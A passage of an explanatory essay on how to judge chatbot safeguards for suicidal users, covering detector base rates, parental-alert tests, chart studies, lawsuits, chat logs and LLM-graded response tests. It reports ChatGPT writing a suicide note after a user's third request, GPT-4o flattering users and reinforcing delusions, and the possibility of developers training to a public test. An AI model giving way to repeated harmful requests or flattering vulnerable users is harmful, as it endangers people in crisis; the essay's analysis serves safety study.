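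These errors make it risky to judge a safeguard by the number of flags. Suppose the flagged share falls from 0.15% to 0.10% after a developer introduces a safeguard. Updating the detector to raise its specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% would produce the same fall without any change in the users, but the fall could be misread as a third of the suicidal users getting better. OpenAI acknowledges that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

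### How many alarms precede a death?

Now suppose the detector is meant to forecast deaths. The average person's chance of dying by suicide in a given week is about 1 in 580,000. Suppose also that flagged users have 100 times that risk. This is generous, because near-daily thoughts of death or self-harm were associated with only a tenfold risk in the questionnaire study described earlier. Flagged users would then have about a 1 in 5,800 chance of dying by suicide within the week, so there would be about 5,800 alarms for each death, a PPV of 0.017%.

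With 1.2 million flagged users, that makes about 200 deaths a week, or 15% of the 1,400 we would expect among 800 million people at the world rate. The other 1,200 would be among users the detector never flagged.

A better detector couldn't raise the PPV much while flagging this many people. Even if all 1,400 deaths were among the 1.2 million flagged users, only about 1 in 860 flagged users would die that week. Their risk would be nearly 670 times the average, but 99.9% of the alarms would still not precede a death within the week.

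An alarm is more likely to precede a suicide attempt than a death. In the US, about 45 people attempt suicide for each person who dies by it. If that ratio held among flagged users, about 1 alarm in 130 would precede an attempt within the week. With a specificity of 99.95%, the same detector would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 67% for signs of suicidal thinking, 0.8% for an attempt and 0.017% for a death.

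Human review mainly improves the PPV for signs. Suppose reviewers removed the third of flagged users who showed no signs, without removing anyone who would go on to make an attempt. The PPV for signs would rise from 67% to 100%, but the PPV for attempts would rise only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Reviewers could raise the PPV for attempts further by picking out the users at highest risk among the rest, but that requires predicting who will make an attempt, which clinicians do poorly even for patients they have met in person.

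### What mistakes cost

Kessler's idea of net benefit, from the previous section, gives a simple rule for judging whether a PPV of 0.8% is good enough. If a developer would accept up to N false alarms to reach one true case, meaning a user who would otherwise attempt suicide within the week, the PPV has to be at least 1 / (N + 1). The values of N below are invented.

| Response | False alarms accepted per true case | PPV needed |
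|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | 200 | 0.5% |
| Report to the police | 20 | 4.8% |

A PPV of 0.8% would easily justify the banner, barely justify the alert and fall far short of justifying the report to the police. Anyone choosing real values of N would have to consider how often each response works, because a banner that nobody uses isn't worth even one interruption.

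A banner can also help people who were never going to attempt suicide. Anthropic intends its detector to respond to worried friends too, so a banner shown to one of them isn't a false alarm. The banner's main drawback is probably that people who see it too often learn to ignore it, perhaps including a novelist who later has a crisis of their own. A missed case does less harm if the chatbot's reply suggests a helpline anyway.

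The chatbot can also ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical research in which asking about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. If that also holds for chatbots, asking a user who isn't suicidal does little harm. The answer can also serve as a second-stage check, since it may distinguish a novelist from someone in danger before anyone else gets involved.

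Chatbots may withdraw from the conversation when a user discloses risk. Judd and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one at a time. The participants rated 829 replies. Nearly all expressed empathy, but only 41% named a specific resource and only 14% invited the client to keep talking. By the seventh disclosure, the model was more likely to acknowledge the risk than at the start, but only 16% as likely to invite further conversation. This could happen even when the model has correctly recognised the danger, and a user who has just confided in it may feel rejected.

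The experiment can't show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal, because each new message also added a new risk factor. The model might stop inviting people to continue in any long conversation, even one about cooking. The experiment also tested only one model, and newer ones may behave differently. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply to a simulated suicidal teenage girl. That is encouraging, but Judd and colleagues found that the problem grew as conversations went on, and first replies can't show whether that happens with these models.

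Nobody can take back an alert to a parent or trusted contact, and even a correct alert may go to the wrong person, such as a parent whose abuse contributed to the crisis. Users who know about alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot. If a tenth of them did, the detector would lose a tenth of its true cases, and tests on recorded conversations would not reveal the loss because those users would never have written the messages. Letting adults choose their own contact, as OpenAI does, reduces these problems but covers only users who set up alerts in advance.

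Missed alerts can also do harm, because a parent who has turned alerts on may take silence as a sign that all is well and watch less closely than they would have without the feature.

Calling the police is the most drastic response. AI News' *OpenAI balances teen safety privacy and age prediction in AI* reports that OpenAI may contact law enforcement about a teenager in acute distress, but only in rare emergencies when it can't reach the parents. For adults, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service. If OpenAI instead reported everybody its detector flagged, there would be 1.2 million police visits a week in the illustration above, about 5,800 for each person who would have died that week. Most of the visits would frighten someone who was in no immediate danger, and some could end in an unwanted hospital stay. But someone who says they have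 already begun an attempt could die before a friend reads a message. Calling the police is therefore reasonable in a small number of explicit emergencies, but a detector for general signs of suicidal thinking can't identify them on its own.

### Do ChatGPT's alerts reach parents?

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and extended its parental alerts, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to eating disorders. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, then tested the alerts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the group's testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered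 eating every time, but received no alerts.

The testers did receive four alerts in separate tests that ran for weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource. The testers received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource, and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of history rather than on how serious a message is.

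OpenAI disputes the tests. It told Fried, who reported the findings in *Not safe for kids* (2026), that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the necessary three hours and others for longer, though it doesn't say how many. None of the accounts produced an alert, so the delay can't explain every failure.

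But the tests don't establish that an account's history made the difference. The short test used free accounts and the long tests used paid ones, so the type of plan could explain the results. Chance could also explain them. Four alerts from 792 serious prompts is about one in 200. If every serious prompt had that chance of triggering an alert, whatever the account's history, and testers sent 30 from each of 12 new accounts, there would be a 16% chance of no alerts at all. To separate these explanations, testers could hold the same crisis conversation on new accounts, on accounts with weeks of homework questions and on accounts with weeks of distress, all on the same plan and linked for at least a day.

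Whichever explanation is right, parents can't count on an alert the first time their child confides in ChatGPT. The tests don't show how many false alarms a more sensitive system would cause. The short test included only teenagers in crisis, so a detector that alerted parents after every conversation would have passed. A fuller test would also include teenagers who weren't in crisis, such as those writing essays on *Romeo and Juliet* or worrying about a friend.

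The Institute also compares ChatGPT with mental health apps for teenagers, some of which called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. The apps have an advantage because a much larger share of their users are in distress. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. If 5% of an app's users disclose a crisis in a given week, 98% of the detector's alarms are correct. If 0.1% of a general chatbot's users do, only 44% of the same detector's alarms are correct. To send alerts as quickly without making many more mistakes, OpenAI would need a more accurate detector than the apps have, or more human reviewers.

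OpenAI's own figures don't settle the matter. The company published its first report on teenage users on the same day as the Institute's findings. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report found that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for over three hours at a stretch, and that in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

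The Institute also found that ChatGPT had failed to refer teenagers to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. More displays could mean that ChatGPT was identifying more teenagers in danger, showing hotlines to more teenagers who didn't need them, or talking to more teenagers in distress. The number of displays can rise even if the share of cases that ChatGPT misses doesn't fall.

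## What can reviews of past records and cases show?

In retrospective chart studies, psychiatrists look for missed warning signs of suicide. They collect the records of patients who killed themselves, decide what to look for, and read the notes that staff made before the death. The method is quick and cheap, and it gets around the rarity of suicide by starting with the deaths. Pokorny had to follow 4,800 men for five years to observe 67 suicides, whereas a chart study can start with as many as researchers can find. But these studies usually leave out the patients who lived, which makes it hard to tell whether any sign was more common among those who died.

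### Seventy-six hospital charts

For *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (2003), Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs gathered the charts of 76 patients from across the United States who had died by suicide in hospital or just after leaving. They put the staff's notes in chronological order, and two of the researchers rated each patient's symptoms in the week before death on a standard six-point scale. Staff had recorded what the patient last said about suicidal thoughts in 50 of the charts, and in 39 of those (78%) the patient had denied having any.

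Among the patients who died, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts. That figure alone doesn't show that a denial is worthless or a warning sign. A nurse who has just heard a denial needs to know how likely this patient is to die, which also depends on what share of the patients who lived had denied suicidal thoughts. The likelihood ratio of a denial is the share of patients who denied suicidal thoughts among those who died, divided by the same share among those who lived. Busch and colleagues had only the share for those who died.

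The table shows how much the missing number matters in a group of 100,000 patients. In this example, 100 patients die by suicide, and 78 of them had denied suicidal thoughts. The death rate and the figures in the first column are invented.

| Share of surviving patients who denied | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Suicides per 100,000 patients who denied | Suicides per 100,000 patients who admitted suicidal thoughts |
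|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 130 | 55 |
| 78% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 82 | 440 |

The 78% denial rate among patients who died doesn't show whether denying suicidal thoughts signals a higher or lower risk of death, because that depends on the rate among surviving patients. If 60% of survivors denied such thoughts, patients who deny them are more likely to die than patients who admit them. If 95% did, patients who admit them are about five times as likely to die as patients who deny them.

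In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies that included people who lived as well as people who died by suicide. Among psychiatric patients, 54% of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, compared with 81% of those who did not die by suicide. The likelihood ratio is about 0.54 / 0.81 = 0.67, which lowers the odds of suicide by a third. Silence about suicide is therefore mildly reassuring, but not nearly enough to justify sending a worrying patient home. However, results varied widely between studies, and many assessed patients years before the death, so a denial in the final week could mean something different.

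People still misread the 78%. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of an "extremely low" negative predictive value, which here means the share of patients without suicidal thoughts who do not go on to die by suicide. In the Scottish service they studied, two people died by suicide out of 3,045 presentations, and about half of the patients surveyed had no suicidal thoughts. Even if both deaths were in that half, the negative predictive value would be about 99.9%. Hayward and colleagues are right that the absence of suicidal thoughts doesn't guarantee safety, but they have confused the share of deaths that follow a denial with the share of denials that precede a death, much as Meehl and Rosen's colleagues did in the 1950s.

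### Hindsight and gaps in the notes

Busch and colleagues also found severe anxiety or agitation in 79% of the 76 patients during their last week, and suggested that treating it might prevent suicides. They had a rough comparison from an earlier study of depression, in which 38% of 327 patients, mostly in hospital, had severe anxiety. Severe anxiety alone affected 67% of the 76 patients, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

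Hindsight could account for some of the difference. Staff wrote the notes before anyone knew the outcome, which is an advantage of charts. But the two raters knew that every patient had died, and one of them, Jan Fawcett, had linked severe anxiety to suicide in earlier research. A rater who knows that a patient died that evening may interpret pacing in a corridor as extreme agitation, but attribute the same pacing to boredom in a patient who went home. Busch and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a matched comparison group and raters who didn't know which patients had died.

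The notes also lacked an answer for 26 patients. The share of denials would fall from 78% to 51% if all of them had admitted to suicidal thoughts, and rise to 86% if all had denied them. A comparison group wouldn't fully solve this problem, because staff probably write more about patients who worry them. A surviving patient who was just as anxious could seem calmer because their notes were thinner.

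Chart studies are especially misleading about whether precautions work. Busch and colleagues had records of the level of supervision for 45 of the patients who died on the ward. Nineteen were on checks every 15 minutes or had been seen within that time, and four were under constant observation or with staff. Even one such death shows that supervision can fail, but counting more of them can't show how often it succeeds. Busch and colleagues nevertheless concluded that high-risk patients need constant observation, but their data can't support that conclusion.

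In a hypothetical hospital, staff closely supervise the 1,000 patients at highest risk of suicide. Without this supervision, 20 of them would die by suicide, but with it only 10 do. Another 10 die by suicide among the 9,000 patients who are not closely supervised. Supervision has halved the risk for the patients who received it, yet it would look like a failure in a review of the 20 deaths, because half of those who died were under close supervision. Likewise, if half of the chatbot users who died had seen a helpline banner, the banner could still have saved many others.

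Researchers can avoid some of these problems by including patients who lived. In *The Wessex Recent In-Patient Suicide Study, 2*, King and Baldwin compared 59 inpatients who died by suicide with 106 controls of the same age, sex, diagnosis and admission date. They found seven risk factors, including past self-harm, leaving the ward without permission, and having an important member of the care team away on leave. Staff often take leave, so someone reading only the 59 patients' charts would probably have overlooked that last factor. But case-control studies like this one can't show how likely a patient with one of these factors is to die by suicide.

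Comparing only patients who died is less useful. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide and compared those who had denied suicidal thoughts with those who had admitted them. This can reveal other signs that clinicians might look for in patients who deny being suicidal. But anxiety and agitation, which most of the 157 had, are also common in psychiatric patients who live.

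### Psychological autopsies

Many people who die by suicide have no recent hospital chart, but a psychological autopsy can reconstruct their last months through interviews with people who knew them. Busch and colleagues cite two early studies that reconstructed suicides after the fact. Robins and colleagues found in 1959 that 69% of the people they studied had communicated suicidal intent at some point. Barraclough and colleagues found in 1974 that 33% had made direct threats within a month of dying, or 55% counting less direct remarks. These figures are compatible with the 78% who denied suicidal thoughts in hospital, since a person can hint at suicide to a relative and soon afterward deny suicidal thoughts to a nurse.

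Busch and colleagues had three criticisms of such work. Memories change after a death, so an old joke about dying may be remembered as a suicidal statement. Witnesses also struggle to say when something happened, which makes it hard to separate signs that lasted for years from signs that appeared in the final days. Most of the studies had no comparison group, so a supposed sign of suicide might only be a sign of depression.

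Interviewing the families of people who are still alive would provide an unfair comparison, because only the bereaved families will have spent months searching their memories for clues. McHugh and colleagues left out studies that used psychological autopsies to establish whether someone had suicidal thoughts.

### Chatbots in psychiatric records

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish psychiatrists looked for harm from chatbots in nearly 11 million hospital notes. The notes covered 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The psychiatrists searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and agreed that 38 of the patients had potentially harmful consequences from using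 chatbots. The most common were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

The notes also recorded benefits. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

None of these numbers gives a rate of harm. Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07%, but clinicians hadn't systematically asked patients about chatbots, so most use probably went unrecorded. We also can't conclude from 38 out of 126 that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them, because a clinician is more likely to mention a chatbot that features in a delusion than one that helped with a shopping list.

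The notes don't even show whether harm or benefit was more common. They record 38 patients harmed and 32 helped, but clinicians may have noted a different share of each. If they noted one in five cases of harm and one in 200 cases of benefit, 190 patients were harmed and 6,400 helped. But patients might hide harmful use. If clinicians noted one in 50 cases of harm and one in ten cases of benefit, 1,900 patients were harmed and 320 helped.

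Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study had found only a small fraction of the cases of harm. It probably did miss many, but it must have missed many cases of benefit too. He also thought that growing awareness of chatbots among staff explained part of the rise in such notes.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", usually because a chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas that the patient already had. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. For this last group, AI may have been only the subject of the delusion,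 as radio or television might have been for an earlier generation, so a keyword search alone can't show that AI caused a patient's psychosis.

The researchers noted that most of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But 56% of the period they searched came after that date, and chatbots were also becoming more popular. We would therefore expect most cases to come after the release even if GPT-4o was no more harmful than earlier models.

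Reviews of patient records would be more useful if clinicians took better notes. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of a nearly useless entry, and suggests recording how long the patient uses it, what for, and how it affects their beliefs, relationships and daily life. If clinicians asked every patient the same questions, researchers could compare users with non-users. They still couldn't assume that chatbots caused any difference, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse.

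### Cases that reach the news

Journalists choose their cases differently from clinicians. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles for which they could code an outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide. These figures count articles rather than people, so a case that ten newspapers covered would count ten times.

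Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 reported a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. Chatbots might be more dangerous for minors, but editors may also be less likely to run a story about a teenager who recovered. The evidence in the articles was mostly chat logs or screenshots (34 of 61), and only one article relied on police or medical records. Four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation for what happened, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history.

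Cases collected in other ways look very different. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Of these, 55% described delusions and four (2%) described a death by suicide, compared with 57% of the coded news articles that described a suicide. The reports can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users come to harm, because people decided for themselves whether to contact the group. Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection" and say that it can't establish prevalence or cause.

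Their survey has some of the problems of a psychological autopsy. Users wrote 95 of the reports about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in the second group of reports, and loss of insight 38 points more common. The relatives may have noticed what the users couldn't, or reported more severe cases. The questions also affected the results. The form for relatives included a direct question about isolation but none about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Only 9% of their reports mentioned a diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand reports, so the 9% is not good evidence that chatbots mostly harm people with no history of mental illness.

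### Lawsuits and chat logs

Lawsuits have made public many of the best-known conversations between chatbots and people who later died. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the family's case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought complaints over a range of alleged wrongs in a single week in October. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints do not reflect eight independent investigations.

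A legal complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. When a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June, The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) correctly presented her claim as an allegation. A trial could test such claims, but Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that companies settle many of these cases.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of danger. The illustrative calculation in the first section implies that about 72,000 ChatGPT users a year would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would leave distressing conversations, and some of their families would sue. People whom a chatbot helped to survive have no reason to sue. Lawsuits might fall after OpenAI added a safeguard because fewer people died, or because lawyers had become less optimistic about winning.

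Chat logs are better evidence than complaints. They record exactly what the user and the chatbot wrote, in order, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. They can also reveal things that no interview would. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop, some of them about her suicidal thoughts.

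In the log, ChatGPT encouraged Rottenberg to seek professional help and recommended 988, the US crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one the third time she asked. This is clear evidence that a safeguard failed, and a developer can act on it without knowing whether the failure changed what happened.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in other people and "might be alive today". That is plausible, because an always-available chatbot can make it easier to avoid a difficult conversation with a parent. But Rottenberg might also have told nobody, like many suicidal people. We can't tell which from the log, because it records only what happened with the chatbot.

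Most logs that reach the public are also incomplete. In the case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, PolitiFact relied on court records and on portions of the transcripts that his family provided. Lawyers for either the family or the company would choose the passages that best support their side. Even a complete log leaves out whatever the person said to friends or typed into another chatbot. Many logs are never discovered. Reiley learned of her daughter's only because a friend asked to see the laptop, and since the family didn't sue, a study of lawsuits would have missed the case.

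Even complete logs from users who died would lack a comparison group. Nearly all users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week survive that week. If a troubling reply appears in half of the logs of users who died, we need to know how often ChatGPT gave similar replies to similar users who lived, just as we needed the denial rate among survivors to interpret Busch's 78%. OpenAI could let researchers measure that rate by giving them both sets of logs without revealing which users had died. It would first have to link its data to death records to identify those users.

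### What cases are good for

Cases are most useful for discovering that something can go wrong. We can conclude from Rottenberg's log, without a denominator, that ChatGPT could give way to a repeated request. A few cases can even establish a cause if the harm is extremely rare without it. Doctors identified thalidomide as the cause of severe limb defects in babies partly because such defects were so unusual. A few suicides can't establish a cause in this way, because suicide is too common and has too many other causes.

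Cases can also suggest how harm happens. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* draws on published cases and clinical accounts to argue that users tend to develop delusions or reach a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rather than at a single tipping point. If so, tests that grade one reply at a time will miss the problem, and developers need to test long conversations. Real transcripts can supply material for these tests.

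A detailed case can also count against a simple explanation. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, psychiatrists describe the chatbot as one of several factors that affected their patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, not as the primary cause of the psychosis. A news story about the same patient might have mentioned only the chatbot.

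### Should anyone act on early signals?

Østergaard thinks we already know enough to urge caution. He accepts that his study doesn't establish causation, but argues that chatbots tend to validate what users believe, which is dangerous for someone with delusions. He wants clinicians to ask patients about chatbots, and considers it too risky to let companies decide whether their own products are safe. He says countries took about 20 years to begin regulating social media, and he fears the same delay with chatbots.

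Techdirt replies that using a chatbot before a suicide doesn't make the chatbot the cause, any more than using a diary or a search engine would. Bereaved people understandably look for something to blame, and have previously blamed cyberbullying and social media. Techdirt also argues that because experts can't predict suicide, even in their own patients, we should doubt anyone who claims to know why a particular person died.

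The warning about blame is sound, but the argument from prediction is weaker. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer, yet they know from comparing smokers with non-smokers that smoking causes it. Researchers could in principle make similar comparisons for chatbots. Techdirt is right that nobody has shown that the people in these lawsuits would have lived without a chatbot, or, for that matter, that they would have died anyway. It also accepts that some conversations could make a crisis worse.

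How much evidence we need depends on what we propose to do. Asking psychiatric patients about chatbots takes a few minutes, and training ChatGPT to keep refusing a request that it has already refused twice has little downside for users. Both are reasonable on the evidence of a few cases. Telling everyone with a mental illness to stop using chatbots would need more evidence, because people like the 32 Danish patients who seemed to benefit from them would be told to stop too.

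## What do tests of chatbot responses measure?

Developers can't wait for deaths to find out whether a safeguard works, so they rely heavily on response tests. These tests grade what a chatbot says to people in distress, who are usually simulated, and don't follow what happens to them afterward. A response test can show whether a chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, recommends a helpline or refuses a dangerous request. But the score also depends on who wrote the user's messages, what counts as a good reply and who grades the replies.

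### From simulated user to score

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the mental health company Spring Health's open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One AI model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model grades the conversation afterwards.

The model playing the user receives one of 100 personas, which specify details such as age, social isolation and how openly the person talks about suicide. There are 30 personas each at high, medium and low risk, and ten at no risk to check for false alarms. In early versions, the simulated users wrote long, grammatical paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Spring Health now instructs them to write in character and to leave if the chatbot stops being useful, and many do leave, apparently in frustration. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns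 each.

The grader is an LLM judge, a language model that rates conversations in place of a person. It rates five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the proper limits of an AI, for example by not describing suicide methods. The top rating on each dimension is "best practice", the middle one is for flawed replies that are unlikely to hurt anyone, and the bottom one is "high potential for harm". The judge can also mark a dimension as not applying, for example when the user shows no sign of risk.

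The judge's ratings follow from its answers to up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific failures. Questions about the most serious failures come first, and a "yes" sets the rating for that dimension and sends the judge to the next one. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if every answer in the dimension is "no". For example, a chatbot might listen kindly and give a helpline number, but never ask a user who hints at suicide whether they are thinking about it. It would do well on support and badly on asking about risk, and its developer could see which question it failed.

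The result is the share of conversations that received each rating on each dimension, with no overall score. If the judge grades every conversation twice, it gives 100 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 ratings, and testing one developer's chatbot costs about $220.

VERA-MH grades only the text that the model writes, so adding or removing a helpline banner or an alert to a parent would not change the result. Because the code and the 100 personas are public, a developer could also train a chatbot to do well with those personas in particular.

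### Can a language model grade like a clinician?

Spring Health checked an earlier version of the test against human raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues generated 90 conversations between ten personas and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on all five dimensions.

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

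α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians' ratings formed 1,350 pairs, and the two ratings differed in 229 of them. If the clinicians had assigned the same ratings at random, about 975 pairs would have differed. Alpha was therefore 1 − 229/975, or 0.77.

The LLM judge, GPT-4o in the main analysis, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. That doesn't make it a better judge than the clinicians, because a majority vote removes some of each person's quirks and so is easier to agree with than one clinician's rating. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

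The judge was less reliable on the most dangerous replies. By majority vote, clinicians gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". Of the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges, the best caught 90 of these (85%) and the worst caught 82 (77%). A developer using one of these judges would miss roughly one in five of the failures clinicians considered most serious.

When the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because one different answer in the flow chart can move a rating from best to worst. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback between rounds, so clinicians without that shared background would probably have agreed less. The researchers also work for the company and own shares in it.

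OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with an alpha of 0.77. If each clinician approved of half the replies, two of them would agree half the time by chance, and 74% agreement, the midpoint of the reported range, would be (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48 after correction. If each approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and the corrected figure would be 0.19. OpenAI doesn't report the share they approved of, though it describes the reliability as "fair".

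Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the highly rated replies keep people alive. When the clinicians rated whether the chatbot asked about risk, they chose "high potential for harm" 53% of the time because it never checked whether the user was suicidal or safe. That standard comes from clinical practice and is sensible, but nobody in the study observed a user being harmed by the omission.

### How realistic are the users?

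The clinicians in Spring Health's study also rated how realistic the simulated users were, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The median rating was 4 for how they presented as people with mental health problems and 3 for how they communicated. Clinicians complained most that the users repeated themselves, which Spring Health has since tried to fix by giving them a memory of what they have already said.

A more serious problem is that many of the users didn't behave as instructed. Each persona was assigned a low, moderate or high level of openness about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' impression matched the intended level in only 65 of 178 ratings (37%), about what guessing among three options would produce. They also tended to see less risk than intended. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less confident that the test covers people who only hint at suicide, the ones a chatbot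 is most likely to miss.

What "realistic" should mean here is also unclear. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Developers have the real conversations, and some have begun to help outsiders use them. Axios' *Study* reports that Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulated users more lifelike, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. That probably helped, but outsiders can't compare the simulations with the real chats.

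For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used real transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. At each of the user's messages, they gave the model under test the conversation so far and recorded a single reply. The next message came from the original transcript, regardless of the model's reply. This produced 589 conversation histories to test each model on.

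The user's messages in a replayed transcript are real, but they were written in reply to a different chatbot. If the new model urges the user to call a friend, the user's next message still reads as though it hadn't. Replaying a transcript therefore can't show whether a better early reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

Every model that Moore and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, reinforced delusions and flattered users less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and it did better when rerun mainly because of how the transcripts were selected. If a teacher gives a second exam only to students who failed the first, some will pass without having learned anything, because bad luck contributed to their first result. Similarly, GPT-4o's replies in these transcripts were worse than its usual ones, or the transcripts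 would not have been in the collection. A fair test of a newer model would compare it with the rerun of GPT-4o, because some of its improvement over the original transcripts would be due to this selection.

Part of the gap may also exist because the original users had the full ChatGPT product, possibly including memories of earlier chats, which the replay left out. Moore and colleagues warn that their test may therefore understate how often some real chatbots behave this way. They also found that GPT-5.4 behaved in more delusional ways when given more of the earlier conversation, so a test with short histories could make it look safer than it is.

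### Why developers make tests hard

A test that every model passes can't show whether a new model is better than the previous one. OpenAI therefore chose more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm that were especially likely to produce bad replies. In October 2025, its automated grader rated an updated GPT-5 91% compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the August version. On similarly difficult conversations (n = 630), clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

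It doesn't follow that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users, and OpenAI states that its test error rates don't represent ordinary use. The failure rate in real use depends on how common the hard conversations are:

real failure rate = share of hard conversations × failure rate on them + share of ordinary conversations × failure rate on them

Suppose a chatbot fails in 9% of hard conversations about suicide and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.19% if 1% of real conversations about suicide are hard, and 1.9% if 20% are. The test score is the same in both cases. All of these numbers except the 9% are invented.

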